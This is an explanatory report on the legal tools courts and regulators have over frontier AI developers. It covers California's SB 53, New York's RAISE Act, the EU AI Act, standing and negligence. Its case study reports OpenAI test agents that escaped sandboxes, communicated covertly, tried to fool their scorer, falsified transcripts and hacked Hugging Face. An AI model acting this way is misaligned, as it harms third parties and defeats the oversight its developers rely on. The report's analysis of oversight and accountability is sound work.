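# How courts could oversee frontier AI development, and the legal tools they have

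## What can a court do about a dangerous technology, and what can it not do?

Judicial oversight of frontier AI development is the use of courts to make frontier developers take care. Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Judges have decided disputes over nuclear plants, drugs, cars and aircraft for decades, mostly using general legal powers older than those technologies, and they apply the same powers to AI. These powers are especially important in the United States because nobody else clearly has the authority to order a halt. The law professor Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, points out that Congress has created no regime for stopping an AI system, and that state AI statutes require companies to report, assess or disclose but give no official the power to interrupt one.

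### From training to release

To train a model, a frontier developer uses computers to adjust billions of internal numbers until the model predicts text well. Further training then rewards the model for completing tasks such as writing working code. Staff next run evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do or how it behaves, and use the results to choose safeguards, which are measures for preventing serious harm from the model. Some safeguards change the model itself, such as training it to refuse requests for help with a weapon. The developer can also filter the model's inputs and outputs, monitor its actions, limit who may use it, secure the files that contain it and, if the evaluations go badly, delay its release.

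These layers of protection are usually all in place only when the public can use the model. Developers deliberately remove some of them during testing, because a model's refusal to attack a practice target shows little about whether it could. In an August 2026 technical report, OpenAI gave this reason for running its hacking tests without the filters it uses in its public products.

Employees also use unreleased models for coding and research. During this internal deployment, which can happen before a public release or without one, a company may therefore be running its most capable model with the least protection. Outsiders see little of this use. No customer has bought the model, so none can complain, and the company may have no contract or other dealings with the people the model could hurt.

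### Four powers

A court's most familiar power is to award damages, money that a defendant pays for harm it caused. For example, a driver whose brakes failed can recover hospital costs from the carmaker through what lawyers call a liability action. These suits are usually based on negligence, a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone to whom the defendant owed care. A court can also compel evidence. If patients sue a drug company, the judge can make it hand over its clinical trial data during discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other documents, data and testimony.

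An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, with penalties for contempt if the order is disobeyed. For example, a judge might forbid a factory to discharge a solvent into a river until it installs a filter. In judicial review, a court examines whether a government body acted, or failed to act, lawfully. xAI sought such a review in December 2025, when it asked a federal court to block a California law that requires AI companies to reveal what data they trained on, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

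### Which court, and which law

Cases start in a trial court, where witnesses testify, lawyers produce documents and a judge or jury decides what happened. The loser can appeal. Appeal judges normally take no new evidence. They read the record to decide whether the trial judge got the law right, and their ruling binds the trial courts below them. One appeal ruling already involves AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks on computers. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reported that on August 5, 2026, a US appeals court found Amazon unlikely to succeed on a claim against the AI company Perplexity. Amazon argued that Perplexity's agents had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking statute, by covertly accessing private customer accounts.

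The United States has two court systems, federal and state. Federal courts hear disputes under federal law and the Constitution, along with larger disputes between citizens of different states. State courts hear most other cases, including most injury claims.

Law comes mainly from statutes, which legislatures pass, and common law, the body of rules that judges have built up case by case. The best-known part of common law is negligence. The United States inherited common law from England, while most European Union countries rely mainly on written codes. Legislators have to notice a problem with a new technology before they write a statute for it, whereas a judge can apply an old duty of care to a machine that nobody had imagined when earlier judges framed the duty.

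### Limits

A judge can examine an accident only if someone brings a case about it. In federal court that person needs standing, meaning a concrete injury, actual or imminent, that the court can remedy. If the injured party settles privately or drops the matter, no court rules on it. During a case, the judge relies mainly on what the two sides present, so the judgment is unlikely to address a flaw in a developer's monitoring that neither side's lawyers understand.

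A judgment binds only the parties to the case. An injunction against one frontier developer does not stop its competitors from doing the same thing, although they may change their practices for fear of being sued. An appeal court's ruling on a point of law will also govern later cases against them.

Courts also tend to act only after harm has occurred. Yu and Hutson (2026) explain in *Visible to the Court* that negligence typically requires actual harm, so a near miss with no identifiable victim is unlikely to become a lawsuit. The main exception is an injunction, which a judge may grant to prevent an imminent injury. But the plaintiff must prove a danger that has not yet caused harm, and when the danger is a model inside a company, most of the evidence will be in the company's files.

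### What reaches the federal courts

Yu and Hutson also surveyed American litigation over AI. They searched GovInfo, the federal government's document repository, for court opinions that mention artificial intelligence or machine learning in the first ten pages. The last search, on April 25, 2026, returned 727. One researcher read them all and discarded 168 in which AI was incidental, leaving 559 from 2006 to 2026. The team developed its categories on successive samples of ten cases, had the language model GPT-5 sort the rest, and checked a random 50 by hand. Agreement on the topic of dispute was high, at 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

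| Area of dispute | Opinions | An example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| AI in legal proceedings | 217 | A passenger suing United Airlines improperly used AI to write court papers |
| Intellectual property | 135 | Authors sue Meta for training its Llama model on their books |
| Consumer protection | 86 | The Federal Trade Commission sues a firm over false claims about its AI |
| Data protection | 43 | A user sues the dating app Bumble over facial scans |
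| Harmful conduct | 38 | Plaintiffs sue a railway that relied on AI to monitor its track |
| Justice and equity | 22 | A job applicant alleges that Workday's hiring software is biased by age |
| Anti-competition | 18 | Plaintiffs accuse Meta of using AI to extend a monopoly |

Most cases in the largest group involve litigants who filed AI-generated documents, so the group has little to do with the dangers of AI. Harmful conduct, the category closest to what someone harmed by a frontier model would claim, accounts for about 7 percent. The researchers also took a category for safety and certification from earlier scholarship, but found no litigation that fit it.

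They then compared the opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported AI harms, as it stood on March 16, 2026. More than a quarter of the incidents (261) involved safety problems, failures and limitations of AI systems, a category with no clear counterpart among the opinions. Discrimination and unequal performance made up about 15 percent of incidents but 4 percent of opinions. Intellectual property made up a quarter of the opinions and almost none of the incidents.

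Yu and Hutson conclude that plaintiffs bring the claims existing law already gives them, which often don't closely match the harm. Many suits also end before anyone examines the AI system, because the plaintiff lacks standing or agreed to private arbitration, or a statute gives the defendant immunity. In *Force v. Facebook*, an appeals court held that federal law shielded the company from claims that its algorithm recommended content linked to terrorist attacks, and did not rule on whether the algorithm had caused harm.

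The comparison is rough. The search used only two terms, so it will have missed opinions that use only the word "algorithms". One person matched the database's categories to the legal ones, and the database depends on what people report. The count also leaves out settlements without a written opinion and all cases in state courts, where injury claims are most common.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

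Entry 1604 in the AI Incident Database is too recent for that comparison. It covers a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers.

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could attack computer systems. In the test, an agent must exploit a software weakness and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI switched off some safeguards and ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers meant to have no open connection to the internet. A research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release did most of what followed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, played a smaller part.

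METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both independent research organizations, reconstructs the agents' conduct. About 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. Around 700 took part in the attack. Many had been assigned impossible tasks, and much of their joint effort went into fooling the automated scorer. In their written reasoning, they wrongly assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained the answer. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some agents wrote that the attack was outside their task but joined it anyway.

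According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on Hugging Face's production systems, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face caught the intrusion first, detecting and analyzing it largely with AI of its own. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system, but the company did not yet know whose agents they were. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer checking on its own data. On July 19, an alert about activity inside its own network led OpenAI to investigate. Its staff connected the two events a day later, and on July 21 OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

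OpenAI had earlier chances to stop. In late May an internal team saw one agent using an improvised message board and others reaching the internet against the rules. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On July 4 agents knocked out an internal service. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on July 7.

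OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some early signals should have triggered a faster response. It also contains two findings that could help a plaintiff. First, OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' written reasoning but had not run it on these tests, and the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. Second, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the public product's instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI can answer that it improved the monitoring with hindsight from this incident, so the first result may be overstated, and that a test with every safeguard on would have measured less of what the models could do.

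On August 26, OpenAI released a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood released a 91-page report on their investigation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The METR and Redwood investigation is the closest thing to an outside check, but it depended on OpenAI's consent. The investigators spent six days on the company's premises and worked from about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, excluded its own response to the incident, and could redact anything not already public. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. It disclosed that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators had affected some drafting and redaction choices, but it stood by its conclusions.

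### The four powers and the incident

Hugging Face has the clearest claim to damages. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, chose not to sue, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face CEO isn't suing OpenAI*. He instead asked OpenAI for full records of the agents' actions and $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI had agreed to neither request when The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* appeared in July. A claim under the federal anti-hacking statute would require proof of intent, and law firms cited by Independent Tribune say no court has decided how to establish intent when a program breaks in without a human directing it. A negligence claim would not require intent, but it would depend on what a careful company would have done after the warnings of May and June.

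Fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything relating to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). The Office of the Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) went further and demanded documents under the state's law on deceptive trade practices. Its sixteen requests cover the safety measures around the test, other intrusions by OpenAI's agents, and the name of every employee who has raised a concern about the safety of any model test. OpenAI had until September 14 to answer, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. The subpoena came from an attorney general rather than a judge, but a court could compel OpenAI to comply if the company resisted and the state asked a judge to enforce it.

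California alleges resistance of that sort in its lawsuit of November 16, which accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The suit is in San Francisco Superior Court, a state trial court. The state wants repayment of money that people lost and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation under its unfair competition statute. It also argues that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance, a common-law wrong that covers conduct endangering the community at large, and it wants a judge to order the company to change them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). An earlier suit also seeks an order against further hacking (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking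 again*). OpenAI calls the earlier suit meritless and objects that California has singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. An injunction in either case would bind OpenAI but not the other labs.

Courts could become involved if a government body ordered OpenAI to stop its tests, or if someone claimed that an agency had unlawfully failed to act. Anthropic recently received a similar order. On June 12, 2026, as Perez recounts, the Commerce Department used an export-control directive to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and global access did not return until July 1. The company argued that nobody had shown any harm. The government has neither published the directive nor stated its legal basis. A developer that received a similar order could ask a judge to decide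 whether the order had a legal basis.

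## Which safeguards are legal duties, and who can take a developer to court over them?

Most safeguards began as voluntary policies, in which frontier developers promised how they would test their models and what they would do if the results were alarming. A company can rewrite a voluntary policy whenever it becomes inconvenient, but if the policy is a legal duty, someone outside the company can ask a court to enforce it. California, New York and the European Union have turned some of these promises into legal duties, although the two American laws let developers decide most of what they promise.

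### Three laws

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

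Large developers must also publish a safety report with each new model. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal deployment, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

The duty to follow the framework makes a company's promises enforceable in court. If a company's framework commits it to have outside experts test each model before employees use it widely, and the company skips the test, the state attorney general can sue. But a company can choose to promise little. *How Should AI Companies Approach Internal Use Reporting Under SB 53?*, from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a research organization, points out that the statute sets no minimum safety standard for frameworks. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. According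 to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the state has no systematic way to check compliance and has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

New York's RAISE Act copies most of SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026), creates an office that can write further reporting rules and bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without filing a statement of who owns the company. It also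 cuts the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The new maximum is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer.

The EU AI Act goes further by requiring developers to reduce risks whether or not they have promised to. These duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 calculations falls into this category. A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, details how to comply.

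| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act, systemic-risk models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Publish and follow a risk framework; report on new models, internal use and critical safety incidents | Much the same, plus an ownership statement | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents |
| Applies from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026; models already on sale have until August 2, 2027 |
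| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general; the new office can fine companies over ownership statements | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Can a private person sue? | No, except whistleblowers who suffer retaliation | No | The Act creates no claim for damages; approved consumer groups may be able to sue under a separate EU directive |

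### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face incident?

SB 53 requires a report only for a "critical safety incident", which it defines in four ways. The first three are unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) that results in death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI lost control of its agents when they broke into Hugging Face, but nobody was hurt and no one has reported damage anywhere near $1 billion.

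The fourth definition comes closer. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated computers, and some falsified their own transcripts. The exception for tests may not apply, because OpenAI was testing whether the agents could hack, not whether they would deceive the company. But the deception must also have made a catastrophe materially more likely, and the developer is the first to judge whether it did. LawAI concludes that the breach likely did not qualify. Even if it had, OpenAI would have had to give the state only the date, the reason for reporting, a short description of the incident and a statement of whether it involved internal use.

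Another obstacle is that the duty covers only frontier models, which are those trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed that the research prototype behind most of the attack passed that threshold. California's governor has since ordered officials to recommend a new definition that would cover losses of control like this one. LawAI's *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions* proposes that developers report events such as an autonomous cyberattack or an escape from controls, whether or not they cause harm and whichever model is involved. Staff can observe such events, so the company would not first have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

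The European definition fits badly for a different reason. Legislators wrote it for finished AI products before they added rules for the models inside them. A "serious incident" must lead to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property could plausibly describe the Hugging Face breach, and "property" here seems to mean physical objects. Read literally, the Act did not require a report of the breach.

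The Commission reads it more broadly, and its guidelines, like the Code of Practice, include serious cybersecurity breaches. LawAI argues that this covers attacks by a model as well as attacks on one, since the Commission's examples include a model copying itself out of a secure environment. But the guidelines do not bind courts. The Act may also not cover the prototype, which was never for sale in Europe. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on sale on July 9, after the agents had begun to misbehave but before they entered Hugging Face's systems. LawAI thinks Sol's involvement probably brought the whole incident within the Act.

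Because the duty to report incidents is unclear, OpenAI can largely choose which ones to report. It reported the breach to the AI Office, but not an incident in May in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress can override state law, which is called preemption, and a clause in SB 53 makes the law give way if Congress does this. Congress has not done so yet. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. The privacy group EPIC makes this argument and has contested every federal preemption move since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI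 Laws* (2026).

In March 2026 the White House urged Congress to act (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would block state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The blocked laws would probably include SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In exchange, the draft would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026).

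Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to survive but think the new Congress could pass a federal standard.

### Who can sue

People injured by a model cannot sue under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Both laws leave other claims intact, so an injured person can still sue for negligence or bring another ordinary injury claim. OpenAI already faces about a dozen such suits over deaths, mental distress and other harms that the plaintiffs link to ChatGPT, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*.

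State attorneys general have the widest choice of claims. They enforce the two frontier AI statutes, and they can also use older laws on consumer protection and public nuisance, as California did in its November suit against OpenAI. Because they sue on the public's behalf, they don't have to show an injury of their own. But they need the political will to take on some of the country's richest companies, and staff who understand the technology.

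The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices nationwide. If a developer advertised that it monitors every agent and did not, the commission could seek an order against the false claim. Acting against a company that made no promises would be harder, because the commission would have to show that the company's practices were unfair, meaning that they caused or were likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid. The current commission has also moved away from policing AI companies. In December 2025 it set aside its earlier order against Rytr, a maker of AI writing software, citing the administration's AI policy.

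Shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf. Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, requires directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's central risks. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's supreme court let a suit proceed against the directors of an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board had no system for overseeing food safety. A frontier developer's board that never asked about dangerous capabilities could face a similar claim. But directors who set up a reasonable system and made a poor decision would usually win. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Shareholders can also sue over that balance, but those in a private company must together hold at least 2 percent of the shares, which rules out most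 employees and small investors.

Whistleblowers can sue if a developer punishes them. SB 53 protects employees whose job involves dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers reports of a violation, or of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, made to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. An employee who wins gets an injunction and attorney's fees but no damages under this part of the law, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). An engineer could therefore win back a job without the court making any order about the model. The report itself may matter more than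 the employee's lawsuit, because it can give the attorney general evidence for a case about the safeguard.

### People who fear a future catastrophe

Someone who has not been hurt but believes a developer is endangering everyone will find it much harder to sue. Federal courts will hear the case only if the person has standing, and the Supreme Court has made the test for standing strict.

In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), conservation groups challenged a rule that exempted American-funded projects abroad from a review of their effects on endangered species. Two of their members had visited the animals' habitats in Egypt and Sri Lanka and hoped to return. The Supreme Court held that hoping to return some day did not show an imminent injury. To sue, a plaintiff must also show that the defendant's conduct caused the injury.

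In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists sued over a surveillance program that they feared would intercept their calls to contacts abroad. Some had paid to travel to talk in person. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending" and that theirs depended on a chain of guesses about what officials and judges would do. It also held that the plaintiffs could not create standing by spending money on travel because of a speculative fear. In a footnote, the Court acknowledged that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm instead.

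In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or drug traffickers. The Supreme Court held that the 1,853 people whose reports had been sent to businesses could recover damages for the bureau's careless matching of names, but that the other 6,332, whose files had stayed in its database, could not. The Court accepted that a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk of harm can support a request for an injunction, but held that the risk alone does not justify damages. It also held that Congress cannot give people standing just by making something illegal. If Congress passed a federal version of SB 53 and let anyone sue, plaintiffs would still need an injury of their own.

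Some appeals courts have been more willing to let people sue over an increased risk of harm. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), an environmental group challenged permits for a chemical that damages the ozone layer. The chemical added about 1 in 200,000 to each person's lifetime risk of skin cancer. The group had nearly half a million members, so two to four of them could be expected to develop the disease, and the court let the case proceed. A year later, in *Public Citizen v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*, the same court required both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm after that increase.

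The cancer calculation works because each member's risk is largely separate. With half a million members, the chance that at least one falls ill is about 92 percent. But if a catastrophe that would kill everyone at once has a 1 percent probability, the chance that at least one member dies from it is 1 percent, however many members the group has.

*Baur v. Veneman* (2003) is more favorable to such a plaintiff. A man who ate beef challenged a rule that let sick cattle into the food supply, which he feared would expose him to mad cow disease. The appeals court in New York let the case continue at an early stage, partly because a lower probability of harm can justify a suit when the disease is always fatal. By that reasoning, an even smaller chance of a much larger disaster might be enough. But Baur could point to a known disease, a specific route from the cattle to his plate, and government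 studies that treated the risk as real.

A plaintiff who feared an AI catastrophe would have to show that a particular model is likely to become dangerous, that the developer's safeguards will fail, and that nobody else will stop it in time. Experts disagree widely about each step, and under *Clapper*, judges should distrust long chains of predictions. The judge would also ask what an injunction could achieve if other companies were building similar models. Most federal judges would probably dismiss the case before the developer had to hand over any evidence.

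State courts do not have to follow these rules, but they have their own limits. For example, a private person can sue under California's unfair competition statute only after losing money or property.

### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Under charity law, a court can enforce a safety mission before anyone is harmed. A charity must use its assets for its stated purpose, and OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. Elon Musk, a co-founder who had donated roughly $38 million, sued in 2024. He argued that Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI had turned the charity into a business for private gain, and that Microsoft had helped them. Earlier versions of the suit also alleged fraud and breach of an implied contract. By the trial, the main claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that fairness requires you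 to give back.

A donor normally cannot enforce a charity's purpose after giving the money, because the law leaves enforcement mainly to the state attorney general. In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while Elon Musk's lawsuit continued, but she let his central claims go to trial in federal court in Oakland in spring 2026. The jury advised that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted that finding in May and ruled for the defendants, and Musk said he would appeal.

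Musk's suit against OpenAI showed that a donor with a large enough stake can get a dispute about an AI company's mission before a jury and force the company's leaders to testify. It did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, because the claims were filed too late. Musk also owned a competitor, xAI, so OpenAI could portray the suit as an attempt to slow a rival. The trial was about who controlled the charity's assets and profited from them, so even a win for Musk would not have established how OpenAI must test its models.

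### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

The attorneys general of California and Delaware got more specific commitments from OpenAI without a trial. OpenAI needed them not to oppose its plan to reorganize its business as a public benefit corporation, and in October 2025 both agreed not to oppose it, subject to conditions.

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. When those directors decide questions of safety and security, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety and security committee of the nonprofit's board can require changes to safeguards and halt the release of a model. The committee's chair observes the company's board meetings but cannot be a director of the company. OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

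These conditions are unusual in American law because they give a named body the power to stop a release. If OpenAI abolished the committee or ignored its decision, an attorney general could go to court. But if the committee approved a dangerous model after reviewing it, a judge would have little basis for overruling it. The conditions bind only OpenAI, which had to negotiate because it started as a charity. Anthropic, Google and xAI did not start as charities, so no attorney general has the same power over them.

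### Could the anti-hacking statute apply?

The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) observes that a person who broke into Hugging Face as OpenAI's agents did would have committed a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) argues that the statute could also apply to the developer, under a provision against anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and "recklessly causes damage". A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI ignored an obvious danger when it ran the test with safeguards off and one connection to the outside. Victims who suffer damage or loss can also sue for compensation.

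Recklessness is enough for the damage, but the access still has to be intentional. OpenAI meant its agents to attack practice targets. The agents chose Hugging Face themselves, and nobody has shown that an employee meant them to enter it. The precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite do not fully solve this problem. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program had spread across university and military computers and done damage he did not intend. But Morris had written the program to enter other people's machines. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a judge allowed a claim that a remote software update had damaged a car, but Porsche had chosen to send the update.

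A prosecutor also can't simply treat the agents' intentions as the company's. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* explains that a corporation's criminal liability depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees, and that AI has no intent in the conventional legal sense. The prosecutor would have to find someone at OpenAI who knew enough to show that intent. The warnings of May and June 2026 are the best evidence, since a jury might infer that staff who had seen agents reach the internet knew it would happen again. OpenAI could answer that it made repairs before resuming the tests. Anthropic would have a stronger defense for its own agents' break-ins at three organizations, which it discovered after OpenAI's disclosure and attributed to a configuration error that had left test systems online.

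Amazon's case against Perplexity shows that the statute can be hard to use even when the company knows where its agents are going. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *WarGames, Shopping Bots, and the Statute Trap*, a trial judge found "strong evidence" of a violation because Perplexity had kept accessing Amazon's systems after a written demand to stop and had evaded technical blocks. But the appeals court decided in August that Amazon was unlikely to succeed.

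In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but the order did not change what prosecutors must prove. LawAI calls the argument against developers colorable, meaning plausible enough to try, and wants prosecutors to test it. It also wants Congress to amend the statute to clearly cover developers who recklessly cause a break-in through their agents. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* proposes a new offense of failing to prevent harm, which would avoid the question of intent. The offense is modeled on British law, under which a company is guilty if someone acting for it commits bribery or fraud, unless the company had reasonable procedures to prevent the crime.

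## Can people harmed by an AI system make its developer pay for weak safeguards?

A negligence claim over the Hugging Face attack, unlike a hacking charge, would not require proof of intent. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence is the only kind of injury claim that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. Lawyers for injured people are also trying to sue developers as sellers of defective products, and some scholars want developers to pay for certain harms even if they were careful. The leading cases have either settled or not yet reached trial, so nobody knows how a jury would judge a frontier developer's safeguards.

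### The four parts of a negligence claim

A plaintiff must prove duty, breach, causation and damage. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example that resembles the Hugging Face incident, which happened two years later. In the example, researchers ask a model they are testing to write a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. The worm escapes through a weakness in the test environment and damages millions of computers. Suppose one of those computers controls a factory's furnace, the worm ruins the furnace, and the factory's owner sues.

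The developer owed a duty of care to anyone whose body or property it foreseeably endangered, so the owner doesn't need to have been a customer. The duty is much narrower for emotional distress and purely financial losses. If the worm had cost the factory a week of sales without damaging the furnace, a judge might dismiss the suit.

A developer breaches its duty if it takes less care than a reasonable developer would. A jury usually decides this and can compare the developer's precautions with common industry practice. Breaking a safety statute can be strong or even conclusive evidence of carelessness. For example, if a developer violated California's SB 53 by skipping a test it had promised in its framework, an injured person could offer the violation as evidence of negligence.

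Causation is harder to prove. The owner must show that the developer's carelessness caused the damage. If the developer skipped a week of testing, the owner has to show that the tests would probably have exposed the weakness and that the developer would then have fixed it. Nobody can establish this by examining the billions of numbers that make up the model.

Courts sometimes relax the requirement when it would defeat a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a naval hospital told a woman to take twice the maximum dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. Nobody could prove that the normal dose would have been harmless. The appeals court upheld an award to her husband anyway, reasoning that doctors avoid overdoses because overdoses make such injuries more likely. A plaintiff could make the same argument against a developer that skipped a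 standard safety test and whose system then caused the kind of accident the test is meant to prevent.

Finally, the plaintiff must have suffered actual damage. When a Hawaii resident sued OpenAI over its safety commitments, the company replied that he had not alleged a sufficient injury and that public nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm", according to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025).

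### The Hand formula

The best-known test for breach comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbor with nobody aboard and sank. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty to keep someone aboard depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the loss if it did (L), and the burden of the precaution (B). The owner was careless if B was less than P times L. When a precaution lowers a risk without eliminating it, P is how much the probability falls.

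Suppose a developer could spend $400 million on a safeguard that cuts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 0.1 percent to 0.04 percent. The safeguard reduces the expected harm by $600 million (0.06 percent of $1 trillion), which is more than it costs, so leaving it out would be unreasonable. If it cut the chance only to 0.07 percent, it would reduce the expected harm by $300 million, and the developer could reasonably leave it out.

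The answer therefore depends on three hundredths of a percentage point, and nobody can measure the risk of an unprecedented disaster that precisely. Frontier developers have few serious accidents to count, unlike carmakers, which can count crashes per million miles. The burden is also hard to estimate. For example, a filter that blocks questions about hacking costs little to run, but it also blocks security engineers trying to repair software. Courts rarely see such figures, and jurors may never hear of the formula. Under California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, jurors decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted.

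The formula is still useful when the precaution is a small burden. Without knowing the exact probability of a break-in, a jury could find that OpenAI was careless to leave its existing monitoring software off during the Hugging Face tests.

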